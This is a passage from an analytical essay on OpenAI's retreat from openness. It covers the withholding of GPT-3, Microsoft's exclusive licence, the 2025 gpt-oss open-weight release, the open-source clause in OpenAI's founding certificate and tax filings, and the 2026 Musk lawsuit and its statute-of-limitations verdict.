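SuperSummary also describes Altman becoming more concerned about corporate espionage and reducing access to the company's data. It quotes the book on his argument that it was time "to restrict research publications and model deployments" because the models were becoming dangerous. The guide treats the danger as a convenient excuse whether or not he believed in it, but I think it matters a good deal whether he did. Restricting deployment fits the safety explanation, since a company short of money has a strong reason to deploy its models. Guarding against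 espionage fits the competition explanation.

Hao relies heavily on people who had reason to say the quarrel was about principles, because several of them later sold AI in competition with OpenAI. She does not fully accept their explanation, and writes that the split was also about power.

The worst early abuse that SuperSummary describes involved Latitude, a start-up whose product, built on the API, became a source of generated material depicting the sexual abuse of children. OpenAI then started to build automatic filters. The case gives mixed support to misuse as a reason for restricting access. OpenAI's screening of customers had not prevented the abuse, but OpenAI could act once it knew, which it could not have done about a copy of GPT-3 on somebody else's computer. The ability to write code, which had most alarmed the safety staff, was also among the easiest to sell. In 2021 OpenAI released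 Codex, a model that specialised in writing code, and it soon earned money for Microsoft.

### What Microsoft's licence added

On 22 September 2020 Microsoft announced that it had "exclusively" licensed GPT-3. The word puzzled reporters because OpenAI would continue to offer the model through its own API, as InfoQ's *Microsoft Obtains Exclusive License for GPT-3 AI Model* (2020) pointed out. OpenAI (2020) did not use the word in its announcement that day, writing instead that it had agreed to license GPT-3 to Microsoft "for their own products and services" and that existing and future API customers would notice no difference.

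When The Verge asked what Microsoft had acquired, a Microsoft spokesperson said the licence gave the company unique access to GPT-3's underlying code. Unlike an API customer, Microsoft could have the model itself, change it and build it into its products. "Code" presumably included the weights, because the paper had already described the program's design and nobody else could get the weights. The licence therefore made Microsoft the only outside company that could hold the model, though anyone OpenAI approved could still use it.

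Microsoft used GPT-3 to turn requests in plain English into computer code in Power Apps, its tool for building business software. According to The Batch's *GPT-3 for All*, Microsoft later offered the model to selected Azure cloud customers and did its own monitoring for misuse. This made Microsoft a second seller of GPT-3, and the only one besides OpenAI that had the model.

Critics made two complaints, the first about customers. Jay Alammar, a machine-learning engineer, told Tech Brew (*Microsoft Will Exclusively License OpenAI’s GPT-3 Model*, 2020) that some start-ups would "certainly have to adapt and meter their GPT-3 usage". Tech Brew also expected access to the code to give Microsoft an advantage "on all fronts", and described OpenAI as struggling to combine "a noble mission and monetization". The second complaint, implied in The Verge's question, was that a laboratory founded to share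 its work had given one of the world's richest companies something it refused to everyone else.

OpenAI replied that API access would continue as usual, which addressed customers' concerns. Kevin Scott of Microsoft gave a broader answer, writing that Microsoft wanted the platform to be "available to everyone", including researchers and hobbyists. VentureBeat's *Microsoft gets exclusive license for OpenAI's GPT-3 language model* quoted him on an opportunity to expand Azure in a way that "democratizes AI technology". Scott meant that everyone could use GPT-3 as a service, which did not help researchers who wanted to examine the model or run it without permission.

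The licence is better evidence for the structure explanation than anything OpenAI did in June. Fear of misuse could explain why OpenAI would let few people have a model, but not why it would promise one company exclusivity, since it could simply have turned the others down. Microsoft had a commercial reason to want exclusivity, as one of its executives had worried in 2018 about paying for an OpenAI breakthrough that competitors would share.

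The Microsoft licence may also have prevented OpenAI from releasing GPT-3 later. Publishing the weights would have made an exclusive licence worthless, because anyone could have downloaded the model. OpenAI did not publish the contract, which may have contained exceptions. But if "exclusive" had its usual meaning, OpenAI could not have decided a year later that the danger had passed and released the weights, as it had with GPT-2, without Microsoft's agreement. In June, OpenAI had praised the API for letting it adjust access as it learned more, but after September it probably could no longer extend that access to full release.

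The licence also undercut OpenAI's argument about model size. In June OpenAI had complained that only larger companies could benefit from models like GPT-3, but in September it gave Microsoft, one of the largest, the fullest access.

### The open-weight models of August 2025

OpenAI did not publish the weights of another language model for almost six years after GPT-2. In 2025 it released two, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) argued that open models would help smaller organisations and complement the ones OpenAI sold. OpenAI was also under pressure from competitors. The Batch described how its turn away from openness had left the market for open models to Meta and others, and then to Chinese developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (Goldman, 2025) reported that Altman had admitted, after DeepSeek's success, that OpenAI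 had been "on the wrong side of history". It also reported that OpenAI had built the models from publicly known components and kept back its training data and most advanced methods. This was nearly the reverse of its approach to GPT-3, when it published much of the method and withheld the weights. The new policy protects OpenAI from rich rivals better than the 2020 one did, which suggests that competition had become a bigger concern.

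Size was no longer a reason to withhold the weights when OpenAI released its two gpt-oss models in 2025, since the larger runs on one 80-gigabyte processor and the smaller needs only 16 gigabytes of memory. Misuse was still a concern, and this time OpenAI tested for it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes training gpt-oss to be as capable as possible at biological threats and hacking, as an attacker with the weights might. The resulting models were less capable than OpenAI's o3, a private model that OpenAI already rated below its "High" level of danger, though in biology they may have slightly exceeded other open models. Wallace and colleagues wrote that these findings contributed to the decision to release the weights, and three outside groups of experts reviewed the method. OpenAI could not have run the whole procedure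 in 2020, when models barely had these abilities, but it could have told the public what test result would have let it release GPT-3. Revenue is harder to rule out as a reason for withholding GPT-3. OpenAI gave away two models in 2025 despite having far more investors than in 2020, but it was also selling better models at the time.

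## The open-source clause in OpenAI's legal papers and the Musk trial

In his lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk claimed that he had donated on the conditions that it remain a nonprofit and that its technology be open source. The second condition has some basis in OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, the document that created the corporation and set out its purposes. OpenAI filed it in Delaware on 8 December 2015, three days before the public launch. In the third article, OpenAI stated that it "will seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable".

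### What the clause required

"Seek" commits OpenAI to trying, but does not specify how hard. "When applicable" leaves more undefined, because the certificate does not specify when open-sourcing applies or who decides. That left the decision to the board, which held all the corporation's powers under the bylaws. The clause also uses "technology" without "all" or "its", and does not distinguish code from weights or data.

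The phrase "for the public benefit" could give the reason for sharing everything, or it could limit the promise to whatever the public would be better off having. If it is a limit, the promise never covered a model that OpenAI honestly thought was dangerous.

The clause still had some force. "Will seek" makes sharing the default, so a board that never considered publishing would have broken the promise. The need for revenue, one of OpenAI's reasons for withholding GPT-3, fits the clause badly, unlike the fear of misuse, because the next sentence of the article states that OpenAI "is not organized for the private gain of any person". OpenAI could answer that income from the API paid for research meant to benefit everyone.

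It is also unclear whether open-sourcing was one of the corporation's purposes. OpenAI defined its "specific purpose" in the preceding sentence as funding the research, development and distribution of AI technology. The fifth article dedicates OpenAI's property "irrevocably" to the purposes in the third. If open-sourcing was among them, a critic could argue that OpenAI had to keep using its early donations for open-sourcing even after it changed the certificate. Otherwise, the clause was closer to a statement of intent.

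Donors had no say in changes to the certificate. The bylaws made the directors the corporation's only members and gave members the vote on amendments. According to the certificate, OpenAI has no members, but the directors would decide in either case. Musk had a vote until he left the board in February 2018.

### What OpenAI told the tax authorities

OpenAI made firmer promises in September 2016, when it applied to the US Internal Revenue Service for tax exemption. Thalia Beaty (2024) of the Associated Press obtained the application from OpenAI and quoted it in *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*. OpenAI wrote that it would "regularly release its research results on its website" and share its software under open-source licences. It also wrote that it intended to make its research "freely available to the public on a nondiscriminatory basis" and had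 no plans to help develop commercial products or enter joint ventures with companies.

The application has no qualifier like "when applicable". Eight months earlier, Sutskever had told the other founders that OpenAI should share less as AI advanced, but OpenAI gave the IRS no indication of this. It was not misleading the IRS about its current work, however, since it had released Gym that April and was about to release Universe.

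Andrew Steinberg, a lawyer who advises nonprofits, told Beaty that the application looked typical. He saw no problem with a charity changing its plans as long as it reported the changes in its yearly tax returns, which OpenAI had done. On that view, the application recorded OpenAI's intentions in 2016 and did not bind it permanently. However, the exclusive GPT-3 licence that OpenAI gave Microsoft in 2020 is hard to reconcile with "nondiscriminatory", unless "research" meant only papers, which anyone could read.

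### How the wording changed

| Document | When OpenAI wrote it | Wording on openness |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate of incorporation | December 2015 | Will "seek to open source technology" when applicable |
| Application for tax exemption | September 2016 | Will "regularly release" results and share software under open-source licences |
| Tax returns for 2016 and 2017 | After the end of each year | Wants to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way" |
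| Charter | April 2018 | Expects to publish less |
| Tax return for 2018 | 2019 at the earliest | Nothing |
| Amended certificate | Probably April 2020 | No promise to open-source technology |

A US charity must briefly describe its mission in each tax return. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, collected OpenAI's descriptions for 2016 to 2024 and noted that the IRS can use them to judge whether a charity is keeping to its mission. In the returns for 2016 and 2017, OpenAI wrote that it was trying to build AI "as part of a larger community" and wanted to share its plans openly. It deleted that sentence from the 2018 return and made no other changes.

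OpenAI's accounting year ended on 31 December, so it could not have completed the 2018 return before January 2019, more than three months after it registered OpenAI LP. A charity on that calendar has until mid-May to file, or mid-November with an extension. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reported that the return for 2024 came out in November 2025. If OpenAI was equally slow in 2019, it dropped the sentence about eight months after announcing the capped-profit company, in the same month that it released the full GPT-2. The deletion is therefore poor evidence that OpenAI had given up on openness before it had investors.

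The sentence's removal from the return is also weak evidence that the investors caused the change. OpenAI had already said in its April 2018 Charter that it expected to publish less, and the old sentence no longer matched the Charter. A lawyer would have had reason to cut the sentence for consistency.

OpenAI's staff do not seem to have revised these descriptions with much care. According to Gioino, they kept describing OpenAI as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" in every return up to the one for 2023, by which time the company had been selling access to its models for three years. A deletion is more significant than a repeated sentence, because somebody had to make the deletion, while the repeated sentence may only have been copied from the previous return. In the return for 2021, OpenAI also replaced its wish to "help the world build safe AI technology" with the goal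 of developing and deploying that technology itself, which fits a company with an API better than a laboratory that gives its tools away.

### The amended certificate

The certificate matters more than the returns because it defines the corporation's purpose. In April 2025, former OpenAI employees, law professors and nonprofit groups signed Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop OpenAI's planned restructuring. The letter cites amended articles of incorporation that OpenAI filed on 23 April 2020 and quotes the new purpose as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity".

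News coverage of the 2026 trial gives a later date. KTVU's *Live updates* from the courthouse reports, under OpenAI's closing argument, that "Altman said in 2022 OpenAI publicly amended its certification", removing the open-source mission. 2022 could be the year of the amendment or of Altman's remark. The letter's date is more reliable because its signatories cited the filing by day, month and year, while the KTVU reporter was summarising a lawyer's speech as it happened. OpenAI may also have amended the certificate more than once.

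If the April 2020 date is right, OpenAI changed its stated purpose, dropping a promise to give technology away, five weeks before it published the GPT-3 paper and seven weeks before it opened the API. The timing suggests that someone had seen that the promise would conflict with selling a model. The change allowed OpenAI to withhold models but didn't require it to, and it released Jukebox, with its weights and code, one week after the filing.

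The new purpose is the Charter's mission sentence without its definition of AGI. OpenAI had promised in the old certificate to share the technology with the public where possible, but now it promised that the technology would benefit them. Sutskever had drawn the same distinction between sharing and benefit in January 2016, four years before OpenAI changed its legal purpose to match.

KTVU also reported that OpenAI removed the words so that being open source "would not accelerate competitors' progress". This is the competition explanation, which OpenAI had left out of the Charter, the GPT-2 announcement and its three reasons for the API. The admission is more believable because citing safety would have been more useful to a lawyer defending a charity accused of enriching its managers. But the wording is a reporter's paraphrase from six years after the amendment, and OpenAI could also have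 meant that helping competitors would speed up a dangerous race, which is a safety argument.

### Musk's case and OpenAI's answer

Musk's *Second Amended Complaint* (2025) listed at least 21 counts, including racketeering. The jury heard two against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman: breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. A charitable trust exists when someone gives property for a particular charitable purpose, and the recipient must use it for that purpose. Musk therefore had to show that his gifts of about $38 million came with specific terms.

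Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to throw the claim out in January 2026, leaving it for trial because she thought the evidence was unclear. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* quotes her description of the "two fundamental terms" that Musk said he had attached to his donations, "that OpenAI be open source and that it would remain a nonprofit".

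It was in some ways easier to show that OpenAI had broken the open-source term than the nonprofit one. OpenAI had plainly stopped publishing its best models. But the nonprofit still existed, OpenAI's lawyers maintained that it still controlled the company, and Musk's own lawyer, Steven Molo, told the jury that Musk had not opposed a for-profit subsidiary. Had Musk won, his lawyers planned to ask for a court order holding OpenAI and any successor to its founding commitments, including open research.

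Yet in KTVU's account of his closing argument, Molo spoke about money. He cited Brockman's private journal, in which Brockman wrote that he could gain as much as $1 billion if OpenAI became a for-profit, and he attacked the company for removing the cap on investors' returns. Molo may have judged that jurors would resent a billion-dollar gain more than an unpublished model. The certificate's wording also gave him reason to be cautious about relying on the open-source clause, because OpenAI's lawyers could have pointed to the qualifier "when applicable."

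Sarah Eddy, one of OpenAI's lawyers, answered the open-source claim by telling the jury that no document supported Musk's story and that "no restrictions were placed" on his donations. Sam Teller, Musk's former chief of staff, testified on video that he had not heard of any conditions. His testimony helps OpenAI, although Musk might not have told an aide about every conversation with Altman. Eddy also pointed out that Musk did not make xAI, the AI company he started in 2023, an open-source nonprofit. That is relevant to how much he valued openness, but it doesn't show what OpenAI had promised him.

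OpenAI also argued that the founders had never understood the clause as a promise to publish everything. In its 2025 court filing, OpenAI quoted the clause, with "where applicable" in place of "when applicable", and wrote that the clause matched two exchanges between the founders. In June 2015, Musk agreed with Altman to keep discussing what to open-source, and in January 2016 he replied "Yup" to Sutskever.

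How much those emails count depends on the law. According to the legal notes in Not for Private Gain, Delaware courts follow the plain meaning of a certificate and look at outside evidence only if the wording is ambiguous. California courts also look at such evidence if the wording could reasonably have the meaning it supports. "When applicable" is vague enough that a judge in either state would probably have read the emails. The June exchange is more useful because it came before the certificate. Sutskever's email came 25 days after OpenAI filed the certificate, so it shows how he understood OpenAI's openness then, but not what the drafters meant.

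### What the founders said in court

Musk gave the testimony that bears most directly on openness. On 24 September 2020, two days after Microsoft announced its exclusive licence to GPT-3, he posted online that this seemed "like the opposite of open" and that Microsoft had "essentially captured" OpenAI. A defence lawyer questioned him about the post, according to Local News Matters, a Bay Area news site. Musk said he had meant it at the time, but that Altman had later reassured him that OpenAI was still on its mission and was free to release its technology to the public.

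If Altman did say this, it is hard to reconcile with the exclusive licence, at least for GPT-3. Musk's account of the conversation is also convenient for him, because it explains why he waited almost four more years to sue.

Altman's testimony dealt mostly with control. He said the founders did not want any one person to control AGI and that Musk had demanded that control, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). He came closest to discussing withheld research when Microsoft's lawyer asked what rights Microsoft would have if OpenAI chose not to sell AGI. Altman answered that Microsoft could sell only what OpenAI sold, and that if OpenAI held research back for safety reasons, "Microsoft doesn't get that either". His answer counts against the idea that Microsoft could force a release, but Musk had complained that OpenAI released too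 little.

The lawyers used evidence from Brockman and Sutskever for other purposes. Brockman's journal was evidence about his motives. It supports the structure explanation in one respect, because it shows that a founder who helped decide what OpenAI released was thinking about the fortune he might make. To attack Altman's honesty, Molo asked him about Sutskever's 2023 statement to the board that Altman had shown a pattern of lying. Neither piece of evidence establishes what the founders had agreed about publishing.

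### The verdict

On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found for OpenAI. They decided only that Musk had sued too late. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reported that they found both claims barred by the statute of limitations. The jury's verdict was advisory, and the judge accepted it the same day and dismissed Musk's claims.

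Musk filed the case on 5 August 2024, and the deadlines for filing were two to three years, according to Schrager's *Altman defends OpenAI mission in Musk charitable trust trial*. Such a deadline usually runs from when the claimant knew, or should have known, about the wrong. If Musk knew before August 2021 that OpenAI had broken its promises, even the longer deadline had passed. PBS's *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings* reports his testimony that he realised only in late 2022 that the other founders were "betraying their promise", which would have put him in time.

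His post of September 2020 therefore helped the defence, as did OpenAI's public announcement of its capped-profit company in 2019, after it had sent Musk a draft. Eddy added that any trust had ended in September 2020, when Musk stopped contributing. OpenAI had closed GPT-3 in public view, which strengthened Musk's complaint about openness but made it harder for him to say he had not known.

The jurors ruled on each of the two claims as a whole, so nobody can tell whether they thought the time limit for suing began with the capped-profit company, the GPT-3 licence or something else. They must have either rejected Musk's account of when he found out or decided that he should have known sooner.

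Musk wrote on social media that he would appeal, KTVU reported. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that Gonzalez Rogers suggested he would struggle, because the date on which his time to sue ran out is a question of fact. Appeal courts rarely overturn findings of fact. She said she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot".

### What the verdict left undecided

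The jury decided the case on the filing deadline, so it did not rule on whether Musk's gifts came with an open-source condition, whether the certificate required OpenAI to publish anything, or whether withholding GPT-3 broke a promise. It also did not consider OpenAI's defence that Musk had behaved badly by trying to hire away its staff, or the claim that Microsoft had helped OpenAI breach its trust. Neither side can therefore fairly cite the verdict as a finding on whether OpenAI promised openness.

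Some commentary has treated the promise as firmer than it was. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* describes the founding commitment as a plain promise to develop AI as open source, with models, code and research free to use. The certificate contains no such promise. The tax application came closer, at least for OpenAI's software and research, but it was describing the company's plans.

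The verdict concerned only Musk's delay. The attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise OpenAI's charity on the public's behalf, and the jury did not consider what they could enforce. They would have little basis for enforcing openness, however, because OpenAI has replaced the purpose in its certificate. *Not for Private Gain* listed six safeguards for the two officials to protect, including the cap on profits, the independent board and the promise to help a rival close to AGI, but publishing research was not one of them.
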